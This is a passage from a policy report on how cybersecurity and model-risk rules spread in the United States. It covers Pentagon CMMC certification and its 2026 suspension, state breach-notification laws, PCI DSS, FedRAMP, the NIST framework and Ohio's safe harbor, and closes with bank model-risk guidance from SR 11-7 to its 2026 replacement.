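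A posted score can be far too high. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, posted a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the score in the database until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it.

The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the False Claims Act case. The act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. It also lets a private person, often an employee, sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. A contractor that bills the Pentagon while misreporting its security can be liable under the act even if no one has stolen any data.

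The Justice Department began a program for such cases in October 2021. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, agreed to pay $9 million in 2022 to settle a suit by its former head of cybersecurity. Penn State University paid $1.25 million in 2024. In 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses paid $8.4 million, and a research arm of Georgia Tech paid $875,000 over allegations that included reporting a false score of 98.

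These sums would hurt a small supplier, but the Pentagon relies on roughly 200,000 companies and there have been only a few settlements a year, so in the decision rule L is large and p is very small. The suits also depend on an insider who knows about the problem and is willing to report it. That probably makes large firms with security staff easier to catch than a shop where the owner fills in the form.

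### Certification and its suspension

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was the Pentagon's answer to unreliable scores. It added few security requirements, and mainly changed who checks them. The first version, in 2020, drew complaints about its cost and complexity, especially from small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of defense suppliers. The Pentagon simplified it in November 2021 and issued the final program rule in October 2024. GAO describes three levels:

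| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information about a federal contract | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from SP 800-171 | The company or, for defense-related CUI, a private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that needs extra protection | The same 110, plus 24 from a second NIST publication | A Pentagon assessment center, every three years |

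At levels 2 and 3, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. A second Pentagon rule (Federal Register, 2025) put CMMC into contracts and required subcontractors to submit their own affirmations and self-assessment results.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the program in four phases. Phase I began on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments. Phase II would have brought in private assessors a year later. The Pentagon planned to add level 3 audits in November 2027 and apply the program to all covered contracts in November 2028.

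The Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later milestones on July 13, 2026, four months before Phase II was due. The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and said the program was driving innovative companies out of defense work.

The cost figures come mainly from the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that advocates for small firms and had pressed for the change. In its news release, SBA (2026) put the total cost of compliance at up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment. The Pentagon's estimates had ranged from $4,042 to $117,768 but covered only the assessment.

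SBA also estimated that a small firm allowed to assess itself would spend about $388,600, roughly two-thirds as much. If the two groups of firms are similar, most of the expense comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, which contractors already had to do before CMMC existed. The suspension would then save an honest firm perhaps a third of the total, and much more for a firm that had been posting a false score.

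The shortage of assessors is easier to confirm. In December 2025 the program had 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead a team. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) gives the Pentagon's earlier estimate that about 80,000 companies would need Phase II certification. To certify them all over three years, each lead assessor would have to run about 90 audits a year, or nearly two a week. Many companies weren't ready either. The same article cites an October 2025 survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, in which only 1 percent of contractors felt fully prepared for the audits.

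GAO had warned about the shortage in March 2026. Pentagon officials told its auditors they had not planned for outside factors, such as the supply of assessors, because the department could not control them. They intended to waive the requirement where necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose, and the Pentagon accepted its recommendation to plan for such problems.

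The evidence that suppliers were leaving is thinner. Some small and mid-sized aerospace suppliers told Reuters that costs and long waits for audits were making them reconsider defense work (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*). In another Reuters report, by Lampert and Stone, three aerospace companies each described a handful of suppliers that would not comply. An industry association told the same reporters that firms with commercial customers were among those thinking of leaving. Neither report counts departures, and most of the sources wanted a lighter rule. But their accounts fit the first step of the decision rule. A machine shop that earns 5 percent of its revenue from defense work may sensibly give that work up.

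The suspension of CMMC Phase II did not change contractors' underlying obligations. They must still complete Phase I self-assessments and protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) under clause 7012. The Pentagon still enforces revision 2 of SP 800-171 through self-assessments and some of its own inspections. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, a law firm's alert (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), describes a separate memorandum on how contracting officers should treat open solicitations and existing contracts.

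With outside audits on hold, more depends on the affirmation each contractor signs. *CMMC Updates*, from NCMBC, a North Carolina business center that helps firms win military contracts, notes that a signed affirmation is a statement to the government, so the accuracy of self-assessments now matters more. Self-assessment scores reached a record high in August 2026, but contractors doubted that their own scores were right, according to *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026). *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two industry surveys. CyberSheath and Kiteworks, a data security vendor, each ran one of the surveys, and both companies gain if contractors worry.

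### What might replace Phase II

The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to recommend changes. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, promised to publish its report (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*, 2026). The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said over half of the respondents supported the pause and some reform (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026).

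Davies had two main complaints about the old design. The first was that an audit every three years shows a company's security on one day, while attacks change all the time, so Davies wanted something closer to continuous checking. The second was that CMMC concentrated on data and neglected factory machines, so a supplier could guard its drawings perfectly and still be unable to deliver parts after an attack on its production line.

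Contractors complained more about how the information was labeled. If a program office marks documents inconsistently, a supplier cannot tell which of its computers the rules cover. Secureframe (2026), a seller of compliance software, collected comments in which several groups said that poor marking leads large contractors to impose CMMC on subcontractors that will never handle CUI. This flow-down extends the rules to more firms without protecting any more information. SBA's Office of Advocacy wanted the Pentagon to define the expected information before imposing requirements. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, asked for better execution and opposed weakening the rules.

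Universities, which hold many defense research contracts, asked for more flexible requirements and more access to Pentagon experts (Cummings 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). The Cyber AB, which accredits the private assessors, defended the use of private firms but supported cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the rules.

By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Nothing seems to have replaced the Phase II audits by early December 2026. The Pentagon does not now require the certificates that some firms paid for early, though large contractors can still ask their suppliers for them.

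### Adoption outside defense

There is little evidence that firms without defense contracts have adopted SP 800-171 by choice, and even less that they have sought CMMC certificates. Government reports include counts of contractors, assessors and training courses, but nobody seems to have published a count of civilian adopters. Because the NIST text is free, some companies may use it without saying so. If many did, one might expect to see it regularly in civilian contracts or insurers' forms, but there is no evidence of that either.

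A likely explanation is that SP 800-171 applies only to systems that hold or protect CUI, so a company can keep that information in a separate part of its network. A manufacturer with 300 employees, of whom 12 work on military parts, can give those 12 their own secure cloud accounts and leave the other 288 as they were. Running two systems adds a modest cost, while applying all 110 requirements to the whole company could be very expensive. C2 was different because it governed the product itself, and Microsoft sold the same Windows NT to the Air Force and to everyone else.

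The rules also exempt contracts that are solely for commercial off-the-shelf items, which makes purchasing easier but removes one of the better ways for the rules to reach civilian customers. A company that sells the same unmodified software to the Army and to hospitals does not need CMMC for those sales. The firms with the strongest obligations tend to be specialized suppliers, whose practices other industries are less likely to notice. Congress has since told the Pentagon to build security requirements for AI on existing programs such as CMMC, so the AI requirements could have the same limits.

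Other parts of the government have begun using NIST's SP 800-171. A proposed rule would apply it to contractors that handle CUI for civilian agencies. According to NCMBC, that rule is moving toward revision 3, so a company that serves both the Pentagon and a civilian agency could have to follow two editions. Since January 2025, the National Institutes of Health has also expected researchers who use certain human genetic data to keep it on systems that meet the standard. Many of those researchers have no connection with defense, but they comply because the agency controls data they need. They attest to their own compliance, without a CMMC assessor.

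## Which civilian and state cybersecurity rules became general practice?

Six sets of cybersecurity rules began outside the Pentagon between 2003 and 2018, and some have spread much further than others. A state legislature wrote the set that spread furthest, and a group of card companies wrote another.

| Rule | Start | How it spread | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification laws | 2003 | Covered out-of-state firms, then other states copied it | 45 states by 2009, all 50 by 2018 |
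| PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard | 2004 | Contracts between card companies, banks and merchants | Nearly all firms that take cards, though many fall short of it |
| FedRAMP, federal approval of cloud services | 2011 | Federal purchasing | Roughly 350 services by the end of 2024 |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | 2014 | Imitation, questionnaires and citation in laws | 30 percent of US organizations, by an early estimate |
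| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation | 2017 | State licenses, then a model law for insurers | Insurance version in about half the states |
| Ohio's safe harbor | 2018 | Protection from lawsuits, then other states copied it | Close versions in at least four states; use by firms unknown |

### California's breach law

In 2002 most American companies could lose their customers' data without telling them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) ended that in California on July 1, 2003. It covers any business operating in the state that holds computerized personal information, such as a name with a Social Security number. If an unauthorized person obtains the information, the business must notify every affected California resident "without unreasonable delay". The law lets injured customers sue but sets no security standard. It exempts encrypted data, which gave companies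 a reason to encrypt.

The duty to notify depends on where the customer lives. A retailer in Oregon that loses Californians' records has to write to them, even if all its computers are in Oregon. But it doesn't have to write to anyone else, and sorting a mailing list by state costs almost nothing. From the decision rule alone, one would have expected companies to notify only Californians.

The data broker ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians, telling about 35,000 of them in February 2005 that criminals had obtained their records. Officials in other states then asked about their own residents, and ChoicePoint soon wrote to about 110,000 more people. Sending two sets of letters cost little, but treating Californians differently was hard to justify publicly. Legislators in other states could now respond to the grievance by copying California's law.

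Other states quickly followed California in adopting data breach notification laws. Eight more states' laws took effect in 2005, 19 in 2006 and 17 over the next three years, according to a draft of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). All but four states had adopted such laws by October 2013 (California Board of Psychology, 2013), and the last ones had done so by 2018, according to *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024).

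Romanosky and colleagues use Jack Walker's study of 88 state laws, each of which had spread to at least 20 states, to explain the copying. Walker argued that legislators are wary of untried laws but find it hard to resist even weak demands for a law that many other states have. Luck can play a large part in getting the first law passed. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the California bill, said its passage depended on a spelling error and the quirks of a departing senator, among other things.

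### Why Congress did not replace the state laws

Congress held at least four hearings on data breaches in 2005 but has never passed a general notification law. The main obstacle was preemption. Business groups wanted one federal law to replace the state laws, while consumer groups and state attorneys general wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Each new state law gave the consumer groups and attorneys general more to defend. It also made federal action less urgent, because more people were already getting notices. California's legislators faced no such dispute in 2002 and passed their bill almost unanimously, according to FindLaw's *California Raises the Bar on Data Security and Privacy*.

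The same dispute affected a broader privacy bill in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have preempted most state laws that require "reasonable security" (Curtiss 2026, *Carrot Beats Stick*). Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker and a Californian, objected that it did not guarantee the protections Californians already had. The House never voted on the bill.

Federal notification rules cover health data, publicly traded companies and critical infrastructure. Kesari argues that a general federal law repeating what every state already requires would probably add nothing and could stop states from trying better versions.

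### Did breach laws reduce identity theft?

Supporters expected breach laws to work in two ways. A person who receives a notice can freeze their credit before a thief opens an account, and a company that dreads sending the notice may spend more on security. Romanosky and colleagues tested the combined effect on identity theft in all 50 states from 2002 to 2009. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), grouped into six-month periods, which gave 800 observations. In simplified form, their model was

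log(reports) = state effect + period effect + β × law + controls + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona's high rate of identity theft. The period effect accounts for changes common to the whole country. The variable "law" is 1 once a state's law is in force and 0 before, so β is the difference between the change in states that had just adopted a law and the change in states that hadn't. The controls include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

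The published estimate is a reduction of 6.1 percent. The late draft put it at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent, and found no additional effect from stricter laws. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an earlier version, with data only to 2007, found a reduction of 2 percent. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on the years included.

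The researchers found no sign that states with more identity theft had adopted the laws sooner, which could have skewed the result. A harder problem is that the complaints cover identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets. Company breaches caused at most about 35 percent of the thefts with a known source. If that share holds for all thefts, breach-related theft would have had to fall by about 17 percent to reduce the total by 6 percent. That is a large drop to expect from a letter that many people ignore. Fewer than 10 percent of the people ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

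Kesari used a longer series of FTC complaints, starting in 2000, and compared each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states that had a similar trend before the law. Basic notification laws reduced reports by about 3 to 5 percent. Laws that also required notice to a state regulator reduced them by about 10 percent, as did those that covered encrypted data. Reports rose by about 5 percent where firms had to announce even breaches they considered low-risk. Some of that rise could come from worried people checking their accounts and reporting thefts they would otherwise have missed.

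The evidence that companies improved their security is weaker. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and no later decrease in misuse of the data. However, under a notification law companies disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the counts could hide a real improvement.

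Customers may not punish a careless company. In 2014 thieves stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 of the chain's stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main competitor, with 114 that were farther away. If shoppers were angry, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business. The study found no such loss over the following weeks. Its sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than 15 percent, but its estimate for customer visits rules out a fall of much more than 5 percent.

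Breach laws spread widely, but the studies suggest they reduced identity theft only a little, probably more by warning people and regulators than by frightening companies.

### New York's regulation and the insurance model law

New York's Department of Financial Services licenses banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, took effect in March 2017. Most covered firms must appoint a chief information security officer, test their defenses and set security terms for their vendors. They must also report serious incidents within 72 hours and have someone senior certify compliance every year.

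A license gives the department power over some companies outside the financial industry. The cruise line Carnival, which held a New York insurance license, paid the department $5 million in 2022 over failures that included a lack of multifactor authentication and false certifications.

New York's regulation spread mostly through copying. In October 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' insurance regulators, adopted an Insurance Data Security Model Law for legislatures to enact. The model law follows New York's approach, and its drafters noted that an insurer complying with New York's regulation would also comply with the model law. The US Treasury added some pressure that month by recommending that Congress act if the states had not adopted uniform rules within five years. South Carolina passed the first version in 2018, and about half the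 states have since followed.

In 2019, the FTC proposed new security rules for financial firms outside banking. It said it had based them mainly on New York's regulation and the insurance model law, so the similarities are not a coincidence. The final rule, issued in 2021, covers mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. There seems to be no good estimate of how much any of these rules reduced breaches.

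### Card contracts

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) spread through private contracts. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies combined their security requirements into this standard in December 2004. The card companies require the banks that process card payments to enforce it, and the banks write it into their contracts with merchants. A restaurant that refuses the terms cannot take cards. Merchants with more than 6 million transactions a year generally need a formal assessment, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire.

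Within a few years the contract term applied to nearly every American business that took cards, but many did not fully comply with it. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that 55 percent of those it checked in 2016 were fully compliant, compared with 28 percent in 2019. Target passed an assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from its stores.

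The card companies can at least make a breach expensive. Home Depot paid card networks and banks at least $134.5 million after its breach, though its customers may have shrugged it off. Nevada has gone further, requiring firms that accept payment cards to comply with the private standard, PCI DSS, since 2010 and protecting those that comply from damages for a breach unless they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately, according to Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026).

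### FedRAMP

Before the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in December 2011, each federal agency checked the security of a cloud service itself, even if another agency had already approved it. Under FedRAMP, an assessor tests the service against controls from NIST's SP 800-53, and other agencies can reuse the resulting file. A service that handles moderately sensitive data must meet more than 300 controls.

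The work was slow and expensive, and by the end of 2024 the program had authorized only about 350 services. In 2025 it began a redesign that relies more on automated checks. FedRAMP still has a wide reach because some of those services are enormous. Amazon obtained a moderate-level authorization for its ordinary US data centers, so a hospital renting space there uses many of the same controls as a federal agency, but Amazon built a separate cloud for more sensitive government work.

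Some state governments also accept FedRAMP's results when they buy cloud services. The Pentagon uses FedRAMP's moderate level as the benchmark for its contractors' cloud providers. Private customers can ask for a FedRAMP authorization, but nobody seems to have counted how many do.

### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework also began with a failure in Congress. In 2012 the Senate blocked a bill to secure critical infrastructure. Business groups had opposed it because they thought it would lead to regulation. President Obama responded in February 2013 with Executive Order 13636, which told NIST to work with industry on a voluntary framework. NIST published version 1.0 a year later and revised it in 2018 and 2024.

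CISO in Box's *Cybersecurity Strategy Guide for CISOs* lists the five functions in the first version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Version 2.0 added "govern", which makes security a matter for senior management. NIST divides each function into categories and then into specific outcomes, such as making and testing backups. An organization describes its current position in a profile, picks a target profile, and plans how to get from one to the other. It also rates its risk management on four tiers.

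NIST has compared the framework to a Rosetta Stone, and its use as a shared vocabulary probably explains much of its success. Each outcome comes with references to more detailed standards, so a bank that follows an international standard and a hospital that follows federal health rules can both describe their backups under the same heading. Neither has to abandon what it already does, so adopting the vocabulary takes little work. Boards can follow the functions without technical training, and insurers or large customers can organize a questionnaire around them. In 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to use the framework.

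The same flexibility makes the Cybersecurity Framework a weak guarantee, and the AI RMF has the same weakness. Cyberhaven's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2025) notes that organizations assess their own maturity and that the framework describes outcomes, leaving detailed controls to other NIST documents. A company that restores its backups as a test every week and one that does so every other year can both report that they test them.

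Surveys can measure awareness of the framework, but they are much weaker evidence of what companies do. NIST cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 30 percent of US organizations used the framework, and a projection that 50 percent would by 2020. The named users included Bank of America, Apple and Walgreens. The estimate can hardly describe all American businesses, since a typical one has a handful of employees and no security staff.

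Tenable's *Survey Report* covered 338 security and computing professionals in the United States. It found that 84 percent of their organizations used some framework and 44 percent used more than one. It also found that 37 percent of organizations with at least 5,000 employees used NIST's framework, compared with 17 percent of those with 100 to 1,000. Friedman reported a higher figure, 43 percent, from a survey of the same size, but that figure included organizations that only planned to adopt the framework within a year. Tenable sells security products, and it surveyed people whose jobs made them likely to know about frameworks.

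A survey that asked what companies had changed because of the framework would be more useful. The federal agencies that oversee critical infrastructure could have collected such data, but in 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that most had no method for measuring adoption in their sectors.

### Ohio's safe harbor

An Ohio law gave companies a legal reason to follow a framework. It grew out of a 2012 breach at Nationwide, an insurer based in the state, which led to five years of investigations. Curtiss recounts that settlement talks kept returning to what counted as reasonable security, and nobody could say. Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, assembled a group of experts, who recommended rewarding companies for good security instead of trying to scare them.

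Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, which took effect in November 2018, a company needs a written security program that it follows and that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. These include the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171, SP 800-53, FedRAMP's framework, the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO 27000 standards. PCI DSS counts only in combination with one of these. How extensive the program must be depends partly on the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

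A company that qualifies has an affirmative defense against tort claims, such as negligence, that blame a breach on poor security. It can defeat these claims by proving that it met the conditions. The defense doesn't cover claims for broken contracts or actions by regulators. The Ohio Revised Code's *Affirmative defense* gives insurance licensees a similar defense if they follow the state's separate insurance security rules.

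Ohio also gives companies one year to conform to the new version when a framework on the list is revised. As a result, a defense contractor relying on SP 800-171 for its legal defense in Ohio had to adopt revision 3 by May 2025, even though its Pentagon contracts still held it to revision 2.

Legislators in Utah, Connecticut and Iowa modeled their laws on Ohio's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). Oklahoma passed a similar law for hospitals in 2023. Texas followed in 2025 with a law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Its requirements are lighter for the smallest businesses (Center for Internet Security, *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State*). The protection varies by state, and Connecticut and Texas shield companies only from punitive or exemplary damages. Tennessee and Nebraska restrict class actions over cyber incidents without requiring any security program, so their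 laws don't help spread a framework.

This is slow compared with breach notification, which reached 45 states in under seven years. Voters notice when a neighboring state's residents get warnings that they don't, but few will ask for a new defense to negligence suits. There also seems to be no published evidence that safe harbors have improved security, and no published count of companies that have used the defense in court. Ray (2022) argues in *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security* that the law in effect defines reasonable security by a company's process for managing risk. If courts elsewhere accept that definition, it could affect companies that never invoke the Ohio statute.

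### Did the rules need a healthy NIST?

These cybersecurity precedents may be a poor guide to a period when NIST is struggling. Ohio's list includes three NIST texts and also FedRAMP, which takes its controls from NIST. New York's regulation describes a security program much as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework does with its five functions. Legislators could tell companies to follow the "current version" of a NIST document because they trusted NIST to keep it up to date and sensible. With the AI RMF awaiting a politically directed revision, a legislature might hesitate to do the same for AI.

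The objection is persuasive for safe harbors and the framework, but less so for breach notification and card security. California's breach notification law names no technical standard and took effect more than ten years before NIST published the framework. The card companies wrote their own standard and could enforce it through their contracts. These two rules also spread more completely than any of the others.

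The difference lies partly in what each legislature had to define. California's legislators could describe a breach in a few lines because it is a specific event, such as the theft of someone's Social Security number. Ohio's legislators would have needed hundreds of pages to define good security, so they cited standards written by others. A legislature can still require incident reports without NIST's help, but to reward good practice it needs a standard to cite, which could also come from an industry group or an international body.

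NIST's cybersecurity work has continued while its AI work has stalled. In 2026 NIST counted more than 3 million views and downloads of version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, its most downloaded technical publication, and was still producing supporting guides. States therefore have better material to borrow for rules on the security of AI systems than for rules on what those systems do.

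## How did bank rules on model risk spread, and do they still cover AI?

Cybersecurity rules mostly don't address the risk that a secure computer program will give wrong answers. Bank regulators have worked on this problem since at least 2000. Their best-known text, SR 11-7 of 2011, covered the models that banks use to approve loans, value securities and catch money launderers. Software vendors and foreign regulators borrowed from it. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with guidance that leaves out generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

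Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks. The Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversees most other state-chartered banks.

### From the 2000 bulletin to SR 11-7

In May 2000 the OCC sent national banks a bulletin about checking their computer models. The OCC had seen some banks rely on wrong estimates of prices or risks, and others avoid large losses only by luck. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) asked banks to keep a catalogue of their models, have someone other than the builder check each one, and compare its predictions with later events. It reported that banks that checked purchased models often found material errors, although some bankers thought these models needed no checking because they had "met the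 market test".

The bulletin also warned that people can change a model to hide a risk. A modest change in an assumption about future interest rates can make a bank's exposure look much smaller, and senior managers are unlikely to notice.

The financial crisis of 2007–09 made the subject more urgent. Many banks had valued mortgage securities with models fitted to years without a nationwide fall in house prices, and the models badly underestimated losses when prices fell. On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. They based it on "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years". Their cover letter, which the San Francisco Fed sent to its banks as *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), said that checking models is especially useful in good times, when estimates of loss can become too optimistic.

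The OCC's bulletin had focused on checking finished models. SR 11-7 also covered how banks build them, use them and decide who is responsible for them.

### What SR 11-7 asked of a bank

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a *model* as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be expert opinions, as long as the output was quantitative. *Model risk* was the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs. The harm could come from a mistake in the model or from using a model that worked as designed for the wrong purpose.

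The guiding principle was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. These reviewers need the right incentives and enough competence and influence. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model has little incentive to find fault with it, and even good analysis has little effect if managers can safely ignore the reviewer.

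Suppose a bank wants a model to estimate how likely a car loan applicant is to default within two years. The figures in this example are invented.

1. *Development.* The bank's analysts write down the model's purpose, which is to decide on car loans of up to $50,000. They fit it to 60,000 past loans, record why they chose each variable, and test it on 15,000 loans they had set aside. They also try extreme inputs, such as a local unemployment rate of 15 percent.
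2. *Validation.* A separate team with no stake in the model's approval examines its design. The team notices that all the loans date from years of low unemployment. It compares the model's estimates with a credit bureau's scores for the same people, then approves the model on condition that the bank raises every estimate by a fifth until it has data from a recession.
3. *Inventory and governance.* The bank adds the model to its inventory, with its owner, approved use and known weaknesses. The board decides how much model risk it will tolerate. Internal auditors check that the analysts and validators follow the bank's policy.
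4. *Monitoring.* Staff regularly check whether new applicants still resemble the people in the original data. When the boat-loan department asks to use the model too, the validators have to examine that use separately, because boat buyers may behave differently.
5. *Outcomes analysis.* After two years, the bank compares the estimates with what happened. Even with the added fifth, the model had predicted 300 defaults among 10,000 loans, and 450 borrowers defaulted. The bank had set its limit for such errors at 20 percent, so the analysts must recalibrate or rebuild the model. At $9,000 a default, the 150 unexpected ones cost $1.35 million.

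Under SR 11-7, the bank would also review the model at least once a year. It would do much the same for a model it bought, even if the vendor kept the code secret.

Unlike NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, SR 11-7 gave someone inside the firm the job of challenging its models, but it set no pass mark. The bank chose the 20 percent limit, and a more lenient bank could have chosen 60 percent and kept the model.

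### How guidance bound the banks

SR 11-7 was guidance, so the agencies could not punish a bank simply for departing from it. But federal law lets them act against "unsafe or unsound" banking practices, and for decades no statute or general regulation defined the phrase. The OCC had written in 2000 that managing a bank's risks with unvalidated models was "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice". An examiner who found a bank using an unvalidated model this way could therefore link the guidance to a law that carries penalties.

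It rarely went that far. Examiners usually wrote up the problem as a "matter requiring attention", a confidential demand that the bank's board had to answer. Several of these could lower the bank's supervisory rating and delay a merger. For most of the 2010s, the Federal Reserve also ran stress tests in which large banks used their own models to estimate their losses in a severe recession. The Fed could object to a bank's plan to pay dividends if it thought the bank's models or controls were weak, even if the bank had enough capital. A blocked dividend was public and embarrassing, so large banks had a strong reason to pay for model validation.

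But having a validation department did not guarantee good validation. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, shortly after approving a new model that roughly halved the portfolio's measured risk. Staff ran the model partly by copying numbers between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. In January 2013 the OCC issued an order against the bank that listed inadequate model risk management among its failings.

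Silicon Valley Bank came even closer to what the OCC had described in 2000. In 2022 the bank's model showed too much exposure to interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's review, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank, which reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk. The bank failed in March 2023. These two cases show that even a closely supervised bank could follow the procedure without achieving its purpose. They don't show how many bad models validators stopped, since banks rarely publicize those.

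Banks complained that examiners treated guidance as law. In 2021 the agencies adopted formal rules stating that guidance lacks the force of law and that examiners will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with it.

### How far SR 11-7 spread

Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz wrote in *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (2017) that the FDIC had been applying the guidance to larger and more complex banks for some time before formally adopting it. In June 2017, the agency extended the guidance to all its banks with more than $1 billion in assets. In *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), the FDIC said its aim was consistency with the other two agencies.

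The guidance reached vendors next, because banks had to validate the models they bought. Google's *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/machine learning-based risk models* (2023) discusses using the guidance for machine learning, but leaves generative AI and consumer lending for later. ValidMind, which sells software for managing models, organized a customer guide around SR 11-7's three main areas. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the guidance. This is good evidence that SR 11-7 shaped products for banks. There seems to be no published evidence on whether the same vendors test models as carefully for a retailer or a hospital.

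The evidence on financial technology firms is thinner. Many lending apps depend on a partner bank that makes the loans, and the bank has to ask how the app's models work. RiskTemplate, a seller of compliance documents, includes prewritten answers to partner banks' eight most common questions about AI governance in its *AI Risk & Governance* package. The product suggests that banks do ask, and that a small firm might be able to answer without changing anything. Lawyers cited in Sexton (2026), *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, say mortgage brokers may soon face similar questions.

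*Insurers* are regulated by the states, which took a partly separate route. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, which about half the states have since issued. It asks insurers for a written program covering governance, testing and vendors, and lets them base it on NIST's AI RMF. These practices resemble those in SR 11-7, but insurance regulators could have arrived at them independently.

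Britain provides much better evidence of copying. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority issued its own model risk principles, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. Their definition of a model repeats most of SR 11-7's wording. Digital AI Finance's lecture slides, *Model Risk Governance*, also describe the two as similar in structure. But the British definition makes one important change. It allows qualitative output, so a paragraph written by a chatbot can count as a model's output. The regulator also asks banks to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

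Canada's bank regulator issued Guideline E-23 on model risk in 2017. A revised version, published in September 2025, takes effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

SR 11-7 spread well within finance, mostly through organizations that supervise banks or sell to them. There is little evidence that it spread to other industries. Its text was public and easy to copy, but most other industries have no examiner who asks to see the results.

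### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. They also withdrew several related documents, including the OCC's model risk handbook for examiners.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Quantitative methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Only "complex" ones; leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
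| Model risk | Includes damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Validators | Generally people who did not build the model and do not use it | Rigor of the review matters more than who reports to whom |
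| Generative and agentic AI | Not named | Left out |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps much of the old practice, including effective challenge, validation, outcomes analysis and checks on vendors' models. A bank with $200 billion in assets would take the car-loan model through nearly the same steps as before. A bank with $8 billion probably falls outside the guidance unless it relies unusually heavily on complex models. The OCC had already told community banks in October 2025 that they did not have to validate models every year.

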